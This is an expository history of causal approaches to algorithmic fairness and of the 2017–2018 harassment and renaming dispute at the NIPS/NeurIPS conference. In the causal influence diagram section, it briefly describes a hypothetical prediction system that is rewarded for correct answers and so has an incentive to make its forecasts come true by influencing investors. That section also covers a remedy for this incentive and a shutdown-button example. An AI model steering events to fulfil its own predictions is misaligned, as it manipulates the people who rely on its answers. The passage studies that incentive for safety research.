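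A counterfactual is about one particular person, for example what a member who scored 60 would have scored as a non-member. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, answered such questions with three steps that they took from Pearl:

1. Abduction means inferring the background variables from what is known about the person. This applicant is a member and scored 60, so her ability must be 70.
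2. Action means changing the attribute and nothing else that she brings with her. *A* becomes 0, and her ability stays at 70.
3. Prediction means running the equations again. Her counterfactual score is 70 − 0 = 70.

Comparing her with a non-member who also scored 60 would be a mistake, because that person has an ability of only 60.

### Counterfactual fairness

A prediction *Ŷ* is counterfactually fair if, for every possible prediction *y* and every other group *a′*:

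*P*(*Ŷ*(*A* ← *a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*Ŷ*(*A* ← *a′*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

Here *a* is the person's actual group, *x* is everything else on record about them, and the arrow ← marks the intervention. Both sides start from the same person's record and differ only in the group that the second step assigns.

A college that admits everyone with a score of at least 65 fails this test. It rejects the member who scored 60 but would have admitted her if she had been a non-member, because she would have scored 70. A college that judged applicants by ability would reach the same decision in both cases. It cannot observe ability, but under this model it can calculate it by adding 10 to each member's score, which requires knowing who the members are.

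Kusner and colleagues used car insurance to show that ignoring race can introduce unfairness. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges people of that race. An insurer that also knows drivers' race can separate the two reasons for owning a red car. If the relationships are linear, ordinary regression on colour and race is counterfactually fair.

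Kusner and colleagues also proved that any prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Such variables are hard to find, since race or sex may have influenced almost everything on a person's record, including the outcome the model is supposed to predict, such as an arrest. They therefore proposed estimating the background variables and basing the prediction on those.

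### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted each student's first-year grade average from the student's undergraduate grade average and law school entrance exam score. They assumed that race and sex had affected all three, so they could not use any of these results as they stood.

"Counterfactual Fairness" presents two fair models. The first, Fair K, assumes that a hidden quantity, "knowledge", affects all of a student's results and is independent of race and sex. It estimates each student's knowledge and uses that estimate to make its prediction. The second, Fair Add, makes the stronger assumption that race and sex just add to or subtract from each result. It predicts a student's earlier results from race and sex alone, then uses only the difference between her actual and predicted results.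 For example, if a student's average is 3.4 and the average for her race and sex is 3.0, the model uses the extra 0.4.

They trained each model on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest. The error in the table is the root mean squared error, which gives large mistakes extra weight.

| Model | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Both earlier results, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Both earlier results | 0.894 |
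| Fair Add | What race and sex do not predict in the earlier results | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

Fair Add had about 5% more error than the full model, and Fair K about 6% more. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if race and sex affect first-year grades, because the fair models deliberately ignore that effect.

The researchers also simulated what the other two models would have predicted for the same students if their race or sex had been different. The full model's predictions shifted when race changed but barely moved when sex changed, because the estimated effect of sex on earlier results was very small. The unaware model came closer to being fair but still failed. The simulations assumed that the model behind Fair K was correct, so they cannot confirm that model.

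None of the paper's 39 references is safety research, but its acknowledgements include thanks to Adrian Weller, who was then running the workshops on reliable machine learning, for "insightful feedback".

### Proxies and justified differences

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of a protected attribute as a problem, which is sometimes too strict. In the 1970s, for example, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male applicants because women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into.

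Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another 20%, regardless of gender. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first department and 20 to the second, 52 get in. If 20 of 100 women apply to the first and 80 to the second, 28 get in. Gender affects admission only through the choice of department.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) gives people two ways to specify which effects they object to. It starts from two scenarios that Moritz Hardt, a co-author, and his colleagues constructed in 2016 to show what statistical tests miss.

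A sceptic treats every path from the attribute to the decision as suspect unless it contains a variable that justifies it, called a resolving variable. If people accept the choice of department as a resolving variable, the path through it is harmless. Kilbertus and colleagues call any path without one "unresolved discrimination". They proved that in general no criterion based only on the recorded data can determine whether a predictor has it, even when the predictor is the most accurate one possible.

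The other view, which they call benevolent, accepts every path except those through a proxy, such as a person's name. A predictor *R* has no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy *P* to any two values *p* and *p′* gives the same result:

*P*(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = *P*(*R* | do(*P* = *p′*))

Suppose interviewers give 5 fewer marks to anyone with a foreign-sounding name. Deleting the names before training a model keeps the penalty, because it is already in the marks. If the model is given the names, the employer can make it add the 5 marks back, so that the name has no overall influence. If members of the group also get lower marks because they went to worse schools, that difference stays, because the definition covers only the influence of the proxy, which here is the name.

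Whoever applies the definition chooses the proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) compares the meanings earlier authors gave the term, based on statistics, causes or intentions, and concludes that it has no single clear definition.

### Fairness along particular paths

Silvia Chiappa, who later helped organise the Safe ML workshop, worked on a more detailed version at DeepMind. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) called a decision fair if it would have stayed the same when the attribute was changed only along the unfair paths. In the Berkeley admissions example, the direct path from gender to admission would be unfair, but the path through department would not.

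Their method corrects a person's data before making a prediction. Suppose a biased test takes 10 points from members of a group. The test result also determines who gets extra coaching, so each lost point lowers a later course mark by 0.2. The college predicts success by adding half the test score to the course mark. The bias therefore lowers a member's predicted score by 10 × 0.5 = 5 points directly and 10 × 0.2 = 2 points through the course mark, and the method restores all 7. If members also have lower course marks because they choose harder courses, and the college considers that path fair, the method does not correct for that difference.

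Earlier methods lost more information than repairing the score does, since a repaired score keeps what the original reveals about the individual student. Chiappa and Gillam showed that in a linear example like this one, the approach of Kilbertus and colleagues would remove the test score from the prediction. A method by Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser would replace the student's own score with an average.

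These methods cannot decide which causal paths are fair. For example, a university might consider applicants' departments in order to fill its places sensibly, or it might cut places in the departments that women prefer in order to admit fewer women. The two cases differ in the university's goal, but an ordinary causal graph leaves that goal out and has the same arrows in both.

### Causal influence diagrams

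Decision analysts developed influence diagrams, a kind of graph that includes goals, in the 1980s to help people make better choices. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Tom Everitt, Pedro Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Shane Legg used them to predict what a system would do if it pursued its objective well.

The running example is a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. It uses data from a fitness tracker, and its objective is the person's fitness.

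| Node | Kind | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | Chance | Nothing in the diagram |
| Step count | Chance | Physical activity |
| Estimated walking distance | Chance | Step count |
| Calorie recommendation | Decision | Step count, estimated walking distance |
| Fitness | Utility | Physical activity, calorie recommendation |

The decision node represents the program's choice, and the arrows into it show the information available to the program when it chooses. Chance nodes represent variables the program does not choose, and the utility node represents the quantity the program tries to maximize.

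Physical activity affects fitness, and so determines the best recommendation, but the program cannot observe it. It can observe the step count, which indicates physical activity. The estimated distance adds nothing, because the tracker calculates it from the step count. The program therefore has what Everitt and colleagues call an observation incentive for physical activity and for the step count, meaning that its best achievable result is higher if it observes the node than if it doesn't. They proved that anyone can find the nodes for which such an incentive is possible by following the arrows, without using any numbers.

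The same diagram shows which variables the program would gain from controlling. More physical activity would improve fitness directly. Better tracker software would make the step count more accurate and the recommendation better, but a more accurate distance estimate would still not help.

Safety researchers wanted such results for systems that might influence the world in unwanted ways. Everitt and colleagues considered a program that gets a reward whenever its answers are right. If people trust the program and it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may leave and cause the bankruptcy. The program then has an incentive to influence events.

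Stuart Armstrong had proposed a remedy in which the operators flip a biased coin for each question. On heads, they read the answer and give no reward. On tails, they leave the answer unread until the facts are known, then reward the program if it was right. The diagrams show that the program gains nothing by influencing people through its answers, because it is rewarded only for answers that nobody read before the facts were known.

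The paper also has a section on fairness, which returns to the Berkeley admissions example. It compares a university that wants to fill each department with one that secretly wants to change the balance of men and women. Both see only the applicant's department. The first has no use for the applicant's gender once it knows the department, but the second may have a reason to infer gender from the department, which Everitt and colleagues thought might make it guilty of disparate treatment. Outsiders may not know a university's real goals, but developers know what objective they trained a machine learning system on.

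The two lines of research were therefore connected in print by September 2019. Everitt and colleagues cited Kusner, Kilbertus and Chiappa, and thanked Chiappa and several safety researchers, including Krakovna, Christiano and Leike, for their help.

### When the best policy is an unfair one

A fairness researcher would ask whether a person's race will change the decision, and observation incentives do not quite answer that question. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) defined a more suitable concept in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* and applied it to examples from both fairness and safety. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) based their conference paper, *Agent Incentives*, on that paper and the 2019 paper on observation incentives.

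A policy is a rule for choosing a decision from what the system sees. A policy responds to a variable if changing that variable can change the decision, directly or through other variables. If every optimal policy responds to the variable, there is a response incentive. Everitt and colleagues proved that, for a model with one decision:

all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to *A* if and only if there is a response incentive on *A*

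The definition of unfairness comes from Kusner and colleagues. The theorem distinguishes a system that could discriminate from one that must discriminate to do its job as well as possible.

In one example, a university uses a program to predict the grades of its applicants. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The program receives the applicant's gender and high school as inputs, and its objective is accuracy. It could discriminate by gender directly or by race through the high school. But gender does not help predict the grade, so an optimal program can ignore it. The high school does help, and race affects which school a student attends, so the causal diagram allows a response incentive on race but not on gender.

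Adding an applicant's race to the program's inputs, however, would not help it predict the grade, because the high school is already an input and race adds no further information. A developer who checked only whether adding race improved the prediction would miss the problem.

Everitt and colleagues suggest hiding the high school from the program, which removes the incentive. In this small model, that leaves only gender, which does not help predict grades, so the program can do no better than predict the same grade for everyone. A real university would have other information, but race may have affected much of that too.

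A response incentive can be desirable. Everitt and colleagues point out that people may want a system to have one on its shutdown button, so that pressing the button stops the system. The same theorems are therefore useful to safety researchers who want a response incentive to exist and to fairness researchers who want to remove one. This connects the two fields more closely than a shared interest in interpretability does, because the paper names and cites a definition from the fairness community and proves something new about it.

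The result has limits, most of which the paper states. It describes optimal policies, but a trained model may be far from optimal. It covers only a single decision and requires a known causal graph. The graph alone shows that an incentive is possible, but not whether it exists for the actual parameter values or how strong it is.

### Fair labels and unfair predictions

The second joint result was *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, in which Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) asked when a model adds unfairness that its training data did not contain. The group included people from both sides, with Carolyn Ashurst at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, Carey at Oxford, and Chiappa and Everitt at DeepMind.

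They measure this by comparing two gaps. One is the difference between the groups' average predictions, and the other is the difference between their average outcomes in the training data (the labels). Both count as positive numbers:

introduced variation = gap in predictions − gap in labels

In the first example, a model predicts who will pass a hiring test. Of the men, 80% have degrees in maths and 20% in statistics, and for women the shares are reversed. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the actual pass rates of men and women differ by 0.6 × 0.02, or 1.2 percentage points. If the training procedure rewards only correct yes-or-no predictions, the best model predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It therefore predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 60 points. Training the model to give probabilities (51%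 and 49%) brings the gap back to 1.2 points.

Probabilities are not always enough. In the second example, a model predicts the result of a final music test from an early one. Men and women are equally talented and do equally well in the final test, but every talented man passes the early test, while 10% of talented women fail it. A model that sees only the early result gives women an average prediction about 4 percentage points lower than men's, even though the labels are fair.

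The gap disappears if the model's inputs also include each person's gender. The model can then account for the possibility that a woman who failed the early test is talented, which raises her predicted chance of passing the final test from 10% to 14%. Ashurst and colleagues proved that, in general, a model has no incentive to introduce variation if the protected attribute is among its inputs and the training procedure rewards it for predicting the expected outcome.

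This supports what Kusner and colleagues had found with red cars, that hiding an attribute can make a model less fair. But not everybody benefits. The prediction for a woman who passed the early test falls from 90.5% to 90.3%, and she may reasonably object that the model used her gender to lower it. The guarantee can also fail once somebody turns the probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. It concerns only what the model adds, so a model trained on prejudiced labels may still reproduce the prejudice.

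To see how often the problem arises, Ashurst and colleagues generated random six-node models that met their conditions. The gap grew by more than one percentage point in 20% of 1,000 models trained on yes-or-no predictions, and in 16% of another 1,000 that were trained on expected outcomes and not given the attribute. Random models need not resemble real ones, so these figures show only that the problem is not limited to a few contrived cases.

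The same paper found a weakness in path-specific methods, including Chiappa's own. Suppose reviewers consider maths and statistics degrees equally good and give each a score of 5, but unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. If 80% of mathematicians are men and 80% of statisticians are women, a model given only the degree will predict 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics. The path from gender through degree looked fair, but it now transmits the reviewers' prejudice, which lowers the prediction even for male statisticians. Blocking an unfair path may therefore shift its effect onto a path that people have approved as fair.

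Most authors on the 2019 and 2021 papers worked at DeepMind, as did half of those on the 2022 paper, and Everitt and Carey were authors on both of the joint results. The two communities did have contact, but it depended heavily on one laboratory that employed people from both. The contact continued at least into 2023. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) extends the diagrams to several agents, discusses fairness and incentives in the same framework, and models the cooperative game between a person and a robot that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had presented at NIPS 2016.

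### Whether race and sex can be causes

All these definitions ask what would happen if someone's race or sex were different, and some statisticians doubt that the question makes sense. Their slogan, from Paul Holland in 1986, is "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can assign a person a race the way a doctor can assign a patient a drug. Imagining the person with a different race also leaves open what else would change, such as their parents, neighbourhood and school.

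Kusner and colleagues considered it counterproductive to say that race and sex cannot be causes. They saw "changing someone's race" as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible even though nobody could make them all at once. For example, experimenters have sent employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

The name experiments are a good answer to the objection when the question is how an employer reacts to an applicant. They help less with the law students, whose race may have affected their marks through twenty years of housing, schooling and other people's expectations. Computing that counterfactual requires a model of a whole childhood. Kilbertus and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by intervening on proxies such as names, which people can change, but their definition misses any influence that does not pass through the chosen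 proxy.

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes an alternative to interventional counterfactual criteria. The two kinds of criteria can lead to different conclusions about which model to use when applied to the same law-school data.

### Whether anyone can know the model

Even people who accept such counterfactuals need the right equations, and data may not identify them. Suppose half of non-members score 60 on a test and half score 80, while half of members score 50 and half score 70. The test might lower every member's score by 10 points. Or it might lower the stronger half's scores by 30, from 80 to 50, and raise the weaker half's by 10, from 60 to 70. Both explanations produce the same scores, but a member who scored 70 would have scored 80 as a non-member under the first and 60 under the second.

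An experiment could not settle whether the causal assumptions are correct, since nobody can observe the same person in both groups. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable and called the models provisional. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) proposes a later method but still lists the need for a known causal model as a limitation.

In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Kusner and his co-authors argued that the alternatives to causal models also make assumptions, but hide them. A causal model states its assumptions openly, so other people can challenge them. They had also developed a way to approximately satisfy fairness under several competing models at once. Their argument is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it gives a judge no way to choose between two models that fit the records equally well.

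### The policies that causal definitions produce

Sharad Goel criticised the statistical definitions in his 2018 ICML tutorial and later turned to the causal ones. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) imagined a college that wants its students to graduate and its class to be diverse. They proved that a policy required to satisfy any of the common causal definitions is almost always worse than some unconstrained policy in the view of everyone who values at least one of these aims and opposes neither.

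Under one prominent definition, the only policy left is a lottery that gives all applicants the same chance. Suppose, in a variant of the biased test, that half the members who score 60 would have scored 65 as non-members, and the other half 75. The college cannot tell which are which. To be counterfactually fair on average, it must admit members with 60 at a rate halfway between its rates for non-members with 65 and with 75. Similar conditions link those rates to the rates for other scores. The highest of these rates is an average of others, none of which is higher, so those others must all equal it. The same argument applies to each of those scores in turn, so everyone whose scores are linked in this way has the same chance. The fixed 10-point penalty avoids this result only because it lets the college work out each applicant's ability exactly.

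A lottery is a poor policy even for someone who wants a more diverse class. Suppose a college has 50 places and 100 applicants, 40 of them from an under-represented group. Both within that group and among the other applicants, half have a 90% chance of graduating and half have a 50% chance. On average, a lottery admits 20 members of the group and produces 35 graduates. If the college instead admits all 20 of the group's stronger applicants, one of its weaker applicants and 29 of the stronger applicants from outside it, the class includes 21 members of the group and produces 44.6 graduates on average.

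Nilforoshan and colleagues therefore suggest that a college should aim directly at the results it wants. One reply is that their proof counts only certain preferences. A person who thinks that no applicant should lose a place because of race may accept that fewer students will graduate, just as a court may exclude illegally obtained evidence and convict fewer criminals. Aiming directly for diversity may also mean treating applicants differently by race, which the law can forbid. But anyone who supports a causal definition because they expect it to help disadvantaged students has to take the result seriously. Liu and colleagues had found a similar problem with demographic parity in lending.

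### The dispute over demographic parity

Lucas Rosenblatt and Teal Witter made another criticism in 2022, arguing that counterfactual fairness is basically the same as demographic parity, the older rule that a system should approve each group at the same rate. Ricardo Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, rejected the claim in 2024.

The original paper partly supports the critics. Kusner and colleagues base their predictions on quantities that the attribute does not affect, and say that their ideal target is independent of the attribute "by construction". If it is independent, all groups receive each prediction at the same rate, which is demographic parity.

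A policy can still satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. In the example with two stories, a college that admits the top half of each group takes members with 70 and non-members with 80. The approval rates are equal, so the policy satisfies demographic parity in both stories. If the test lowers every member's score by 10 points, the policy is also counterfactually fair, because a member with 70 would have scored 80 as a non-member and still been admitted. In the other story, the policy is not counterfactually fair, because she would have scored 60 as a non-member and been rejected.

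A system can also satisfy a causal rule but violate parity. Kilbertus and colleagues noted that an attribute and a prediction can be statistically related even if no causal path leads from one to the other. Suppose the region where people grow up affects both their religion and their income, but religion does not affect income. A lender that looks only at income is then counterfactually fair with respect to religion, yet it may approve one religious group more often than another. Kusner and colleagues would probably answer that the lender should also protect region, since they expect the causes of a protected attribute to be protected. The lender could then no longer use unadjusted income, and the two rules would again require similar things.

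## Harassment, inclusion and the change of name, 2017–2018

Several fairness researchers also addressed unfair treatment at the conferences where they presented. From 2016, women and black researchers described exclusion and harassment at machine learning meetings. In 2018, after a dispute over the acronym "NIPS", the conference dropped it about two weeks before that year's meeting.

### Black in AI

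Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist from Addis Ababa who had studied computer vision at Stanford, went to NIPS 2016 in Barcelona, where someone told her that an estimated 8,500 people were attending. She counted six black people and was "literally panicking", as she recalled in MIT Technology Review's *We're in a diversity crisis*. Machine learning was starting to affect every part of society, and companies were talking a lot about diversity, but she saw little action.

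The Correspondent's *Algorithms that run our lives are racist and sexist* gives different numbers, with Gebru and four other black people among about 5,000 attendees. That attendance figure is closer to the official count. One person cannot see everybody at such a large event, but even if Gebru missed nine black attendees for every one she noticed, black people would have made up only about 1% of the total.

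Gebru already kept a small mailing list, adding any black person she came across in the field. She and a few friends turned it into an organisation, Black in AI, which ran its first workshop at NIPS 2017 in Long Beach. Women in Machine Learning had been running a workshop alongside the conference for more than a decade. According to The Correspondent, Gebru had until then been wary of the label "activist", because she wanted colleagues to know her mainly for her technical research.

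### Long Beach and Kristian Lum's essay

In the week of Kate Crawford's keynote on bias, other attendees complained about the conference's social events. Bloomberg's *Google Researcher Accused of Sexual Harassment, Roiling AI Field* (2017) reported that some found aspects of the parties inappropriate and potentially offensive to women. They also objected to a joke at the closing party about the sexual misconduct allegations against Al Franken, an American senator. Bradley Carlin, a University of Minnesota biostatistician who played keyboards in an amateur band, had made the joke, and he apologised on the band's Facebook page after complaints on Twitter. A year later The Register's *Top AI conference NIPS won't change its name amid growing protest* (2018) described what was apparently the same incident more strongly, as a rape joke.

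The statistician Kristian Lum was not in Long Beach, but she heard about the joke. That December she published an essay about harassment she said she had experienced at academic meetings. She alleged that a respected academic had touched her leg while she was giving an informal presentation at a conference on Bayesian statistics in 2010, told her that her dress was "too sexy", and later sent her messages full of innuendo. She also alleged that a man she called "S" had grabbed her at the same conference while she was swimming with other researchers, and that he had taken advantage of a more junior person.

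Lum named neither man in connection with these allegations. Bloomberg, citing people who knew of the alleged conduct, identified the academic as Carlin and "S" as Steven Scott, a senior researcher at Google. Scott replied that he would love to tell his side of the story but that reporters would have to get it from Google's press office. Carlin wrote that he would like to defend himself but could say nothing more publicly until his university finished its investigation.

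Google suspended Scott that week. According to Bloomberg's *Google Researcher Ousted After Allegations of Sexual Harassment* (2018), the company said in January that it had conducted an internal investigation and that he no longer worked there, but did not say what the investigation had found. Kahn (2019) wrote in *Sexual Harassment Issues Highlighted at a Leading A.I. Conference* that Google had eventually fired Scott and that Carlin had resigned.

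In her essay, Lum also discussed why such conduct continued. She expected that people would be even less willing to see S's behaviour as a problem because he worked for a large technology company. In October 2017 she learned that he was a candidate for the board of the International Society for Bayesian Analysis. She wrote that she privately told the society's president about her concerns, seven years after the event, and that the society then took him off the ballot.

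Other researchers came forward with similar accounts. Katherine Heller, a machine learning researcher at Duke University, told Bloomberg that Scott had acted inappropriately towards one of her former students, and that several women had contacted her with stories about other men. Leek (2017) reported in *This is a brave post and everyone in statistics should read it* that the American Statistical Association was setting up a task force on sexual harassment. Neil Lawrence and Katherine Gorman, the press chairs of NIPS 2017, devoted an episode of their podcast Talking Machines, *Code Review for Community Change*, to how the community could change.

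### The letter from Johns Hopkins and the survey

In March 2018, professors and students at Johns Hopkins University wrote to the organisers asking them to rename the conference, according to Synced (2018). The journalist Sam Shead, in a report reposted on the website Madan, dates the letter to April and says more than 120 people signed it.

Most of its text survives in a later petition, *#ProtestNIPS*. "Nips" is slang for nipples, and the signatories thought the puns added to a hostile environment. They cited a pre-conference event called "TITS" and T-shirts reading "my NIPS are NP-hard" ("NP-hard" is a computing term for very difficult problems). One laboratory at the university had banned its members from taking part in NIPS 2018. The signatories also wanted a code of conduct with stated consequences for harassment and described a new name as a symbolic step alongside such measures.

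The board announced in April that it was considering a change of name, and later sent a survey to 23,300 people who had attended in the previous five years. About one in ten replied. The Register published the full results.

| | Women | Men | Other or not disclosed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a change | 130 (44%) | 530 (28%) | 14 (15%) | 674 (30%) |
| Neutral | 47 (16%) | 322 (17%) | 9 (9%) | 378 (17%) |
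| Against a change | 117 (40%) | 1,029 (55%) | 72 (76%) | 1,218 (54%) |
| Total | 294 | 1,881 | 95 | 2,270 |

On 22 October the board said it would keep the name because the poll had produced neither a clear consensus nor a well-regarded alternative. Among all respondents, opponents of a change outnumbered supporters by nearly two to one. Synced (2018) reported almost equal numbers on each side, but that was true only of the women. Quartz's *From ISIS to NIPS* found that men in Europe and Asia were especially opposed, perhaps because the acronym means little in other languages, and that North Americans were more receptive.

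Terrence Sejnowski, the president of the foundation that runs the conference, told The Register that the board had looked almost exclusively at the responses and comments from women. Those responses, which split 130 to 117, did not clearly favor either side. If women were evenly divided, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than 40% of the time.

### Objections to the survey

Critics of the survey pointed out that the board had asked only people who had attended, so it missed anyone the name or the atmosphere had kept away. The petition called the women in the survey "the survivors who have not yet fled the field". Fairness researchers had already encountered the same problem in bank lending and in software that loses its minority users. The petition's criticism is sound, but the size of the error is unknown because nobody surveyed the people who stayed away.

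In *What's in a name?*, Witten, Fertig and colleagues (2018) also objected to how the board had counted the answers. The board had given the same weight to a woman who felt marginalised by the name as to a person who simply preferred to keep it. Witten and colleagues compared this with treating false positives and false negatives as equally bad, when the right weights depend on the context. If each supporter of a change had counted twice, the total would have been 1,348 to 1,218 in favour.

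Such weighting is reasonable if the people on one side have much more at stake. But a survey about agreement does not measure how much is at stake, and some of the women who opposed the change also cared about the issue. Gizmodo Australia quoted one who complained that the board saw her "as a woman first and a scientist second". Another, according to Packt Hub, said that male academics had harassed her and that she wanted the problem addressed, but that she found this approach almost offensive.

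Sejnowski defended the survey as open and fair, while admitting that people had told the board its wording could have been more precise.

### The protest and the new acronym

Two days after the decision, Anima Anandkumar, a professor at the California Institute of Technology and director of research at the chip company Nvidia, started a petition against it. She reused the Johns Hopkins letter and added the biostatistician Daniela Witten's Twitter criticisms of the survey. On 25 October she launched the hashtag #ProtestNIPS. More than 1,200 people had signed by 29 October, when The Register wrote about the dispute, and the petition eventually had 2,052 supporters. A start-up also withdrew its sponsorship of the conference, according to The Next Web's *NIPS AI conference renamed after 30 years over complaints of sexism*.

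On 16 November the board adopted the acronym "NeurIPS" but kept the full name. People who wanted a change had already begun using the acronym, and one of them, Peter Henderson, gave the conference the web address neurips.com, according to Shead's report.

The protest was probably the main reason for the reversal, since the survey data had not changed in the three and a half weeks between the two decisions. Witten and colleagues give that explanation, though as participants they had an interest in it. The new acronym also removed one of the board's original objections, made in October, that no alternative was popular enough. Some members had chosen "NeurIPS" themselves, and the abbreviation kept the link with thirty years of published papers.

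### The arguments about renaming

Witten, the cancer researcher Elana Fertig, Anandkumar and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, made the fullest case for changing the name. They argued that the acronym itself amounted to gender harassment, a term the American National Academies use for sexist hostility and crude behaviour. According to them, Elon Musk had made inappropriate jokes about the name on stage at the 2017 conference. Anyone who typed "nips.com" instead of "nips.cc" reached a pornography site, and students had reported that their supervisors sent them the link.

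The word is also an ethnic slur against people of Japanese origin. Prabhu (2018), in *Here's the issue with the title NIPS*, was shocked that the protest had overlooked this. The board had defended the name by saying that its founders chose it in 1987, years before the sexual slang came into use. That addresses the suspicion that they intended a pun, but not Prabhu's objection, because the ethnic slur dates from around the Second World War and is offensive whether or not anyone at the conference jokes about it.

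Opponents of a change worried that a new name would confuse people about whether this was still a leading conference. That matters to a young researcher whose job application depends on a paper there, but the problem is temporary, and Witten and colleagues trusted machine learning researchers to adapt. One survey respondent pointed out that any acronym might offend somebody in some language, and jokingly proposed a random string of 32 letters and digits. This is a serious point for an international conference, but most of the complaints about "NIPS" were about English, the conference's language.

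Others thought the name was a distraction. Ariel Herbert-Voss, a doctoral student at Harvard, told The Register that a code of conduct, childcare, travel scholarships and accessible buildings would make a real difference, and she was pleased that the board was working on them. Witten and colleagues wanted the same measures but argued that the board could both adopt them and change the name. The record contains no evidence that renaming the conference took money away from childcare.

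Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, attacked the change in an email that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published on his blog in December 2019. In *NIPS vs. NeurIPS*, Pinker supported strong measures against harassment but considered the acronym irrelevant to it. He wrote that "nip" was not a sexual word, citing his experience as chair of a dictionary's usage panel. If some people made demeaning puns, he argued, the organisers should condemn them instead of giving up an innocent sound. He thought that protecting women from a remote sexual association was itself insulting to women, and that the episode had made academics look ridiculous to the public.

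Pinker's remedy could work for a joke told in the conference hall, where the organisers can reprimand the speaker, but not for search results or a website they do not control. His authority on dictionaries also helps little, because the complaint was about what people at the conference heard in the word. Some women in the survey shared his view that the proposal was condescending, and neither side could claim to speak for all women in the field. The mathematician Gil Kalai replied to the post that women's opinions should carry more weight on what insults them, which is sensible but does not settle the question when women disagree.

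People on both sides said they were afraid to speak. Anandkumar told Gizmodo's *NIPS AI Conference Changes Name Following Protests* that she had suffered trolling and harassment, and that senior men had ordered women not to sign her petition. A doctoral student told The Register of similar warnings in a leading laboratory. Aaronson, who took no firm position on the change, wrote that researchers had emailed him and Pinker to say they could not oppose it openly without risking their careers. Many of these reports are anonymous, so nobody can tell which kind of pressure was more common. If both were widespread, the public debate is a poor guide to what researchers thought.

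### The measures that followed

The conference introduced a new code of conduct in 2018 and appointed two diversity and inclusion chairs, Katherine Heller and Hal Daumé III. In NeurIPS's *Diversity & Inclusion* (2018), the chairs thanked four volunteer advisers: William Agnew, Timnit Gebru, Shakir Mohamed and Alice Oh. The organisers supported childcare at the Montreal meeting and scheduled a public discussion of inclusion for the Tuesday. According to Wiggers's *What to expect at NeurIPS 2018* (2018), the programme also included a talk on diversity in the technology industry.

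Reshama Shaikh, a data scientist who had helped write a code of conduct for a group of open-source software projects, offered to work with the conference on a common set of rules. She told The Register that she emailed the board in May and waited five months for an answer, by which time the organisers had written their own code with a lawyer's help. She called it "bare bones" because it included so little about how they would handle violations. Without a clear procedure, someone who wants to report a well-known professor has to guess who will read the complaint and what will happen next.

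A survey of attendees had found that many had experienced sexual harassment and thought the conference tolerated a sexist atmosphere. According to Kahn, many women reported after the 2018 meeting that the atmosphere had become more welcoming, which Kahn credited to the new acronym and the conduct policy. The organisers introduced both in the same year as the childcare and the new chairs, so it is impossible to say which of them helped. Such reports would again leave out women who had stopped attending.

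NeurIPS (2019) kept these measures for the following year's conference in Vancouver. The cognitive psychologist Celeste Kidd ended her keynote there by describing her own experience of harassment and urging men not to stop mentoring women for fear of an accusation. The audience gave her a standing ovation. The board has since applied the code to other kinds of discrimination. NeurIPS said in *Our Commitment to Respect, Inclusivity, and Upholding Our Values* (2024) that an invited speaker, Rosalind Picard, had violated the code with remarks that singled out Chinese scholars.

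The conference had less control over who could enter the country. Some researchers who planned to attend in 2018, including Africans invited to the Black in AI workshop, could not get Canadian visas. An older version of Wikipedia's *Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* cites a news report on this. A code of conduct or a crèche could not help people who were unable to enter Canada, and the organisers' main remedy would have been to choose another country.

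### Who took part

Many people who worked on inclusion also studied fairness. Lum was the lead statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit, where she examined software for predictive policing and sentencing, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Data Scientist Helping to Create Ethical Robots* (2018). Gebru did research in Microsoft's fairness group while helping to run Black in AI, according to Halmi's *Role Models in AI*. Hanna Wallach and Jenn Wortman Vaughan, who worked on fairness at Microsoft, had co-founded the Women in Machine Learning workshop in 2006.

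These people also wrote papers together. "Datasheets for Datasets", which proposed documenting training data, was written by Gebru, Wallach, Vaughan, Crawford and Daumé, who was one of the two diversity chairs, among others, according to the notes to Radical AI's *Confronting Our Reality*. A conference attendee might well have gone to the same person to discuss biased data and the lack of black researchers.

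A development team with no darker-skinned women may be slower to notice a fault like the one Gebru and Joy Buolamwini found in commercial face-analysis programs. But a more diverse team does not guarantee a fairer product, and the case for treating black researchers decently does not depend on whether they improve software.

The overlap was smaller in the renaming campaign. Anandkumar, Witten, Fertig and Dean were known mainly for work in machine learning, statistics, cancer research and computer systems. Their arguments about biased samples and unequal errors were familiar in fairness research, but any statistician could have made them. Women in many parts of the field had experienced harassment, so there was no reason for the campaign to stay within one speciality.

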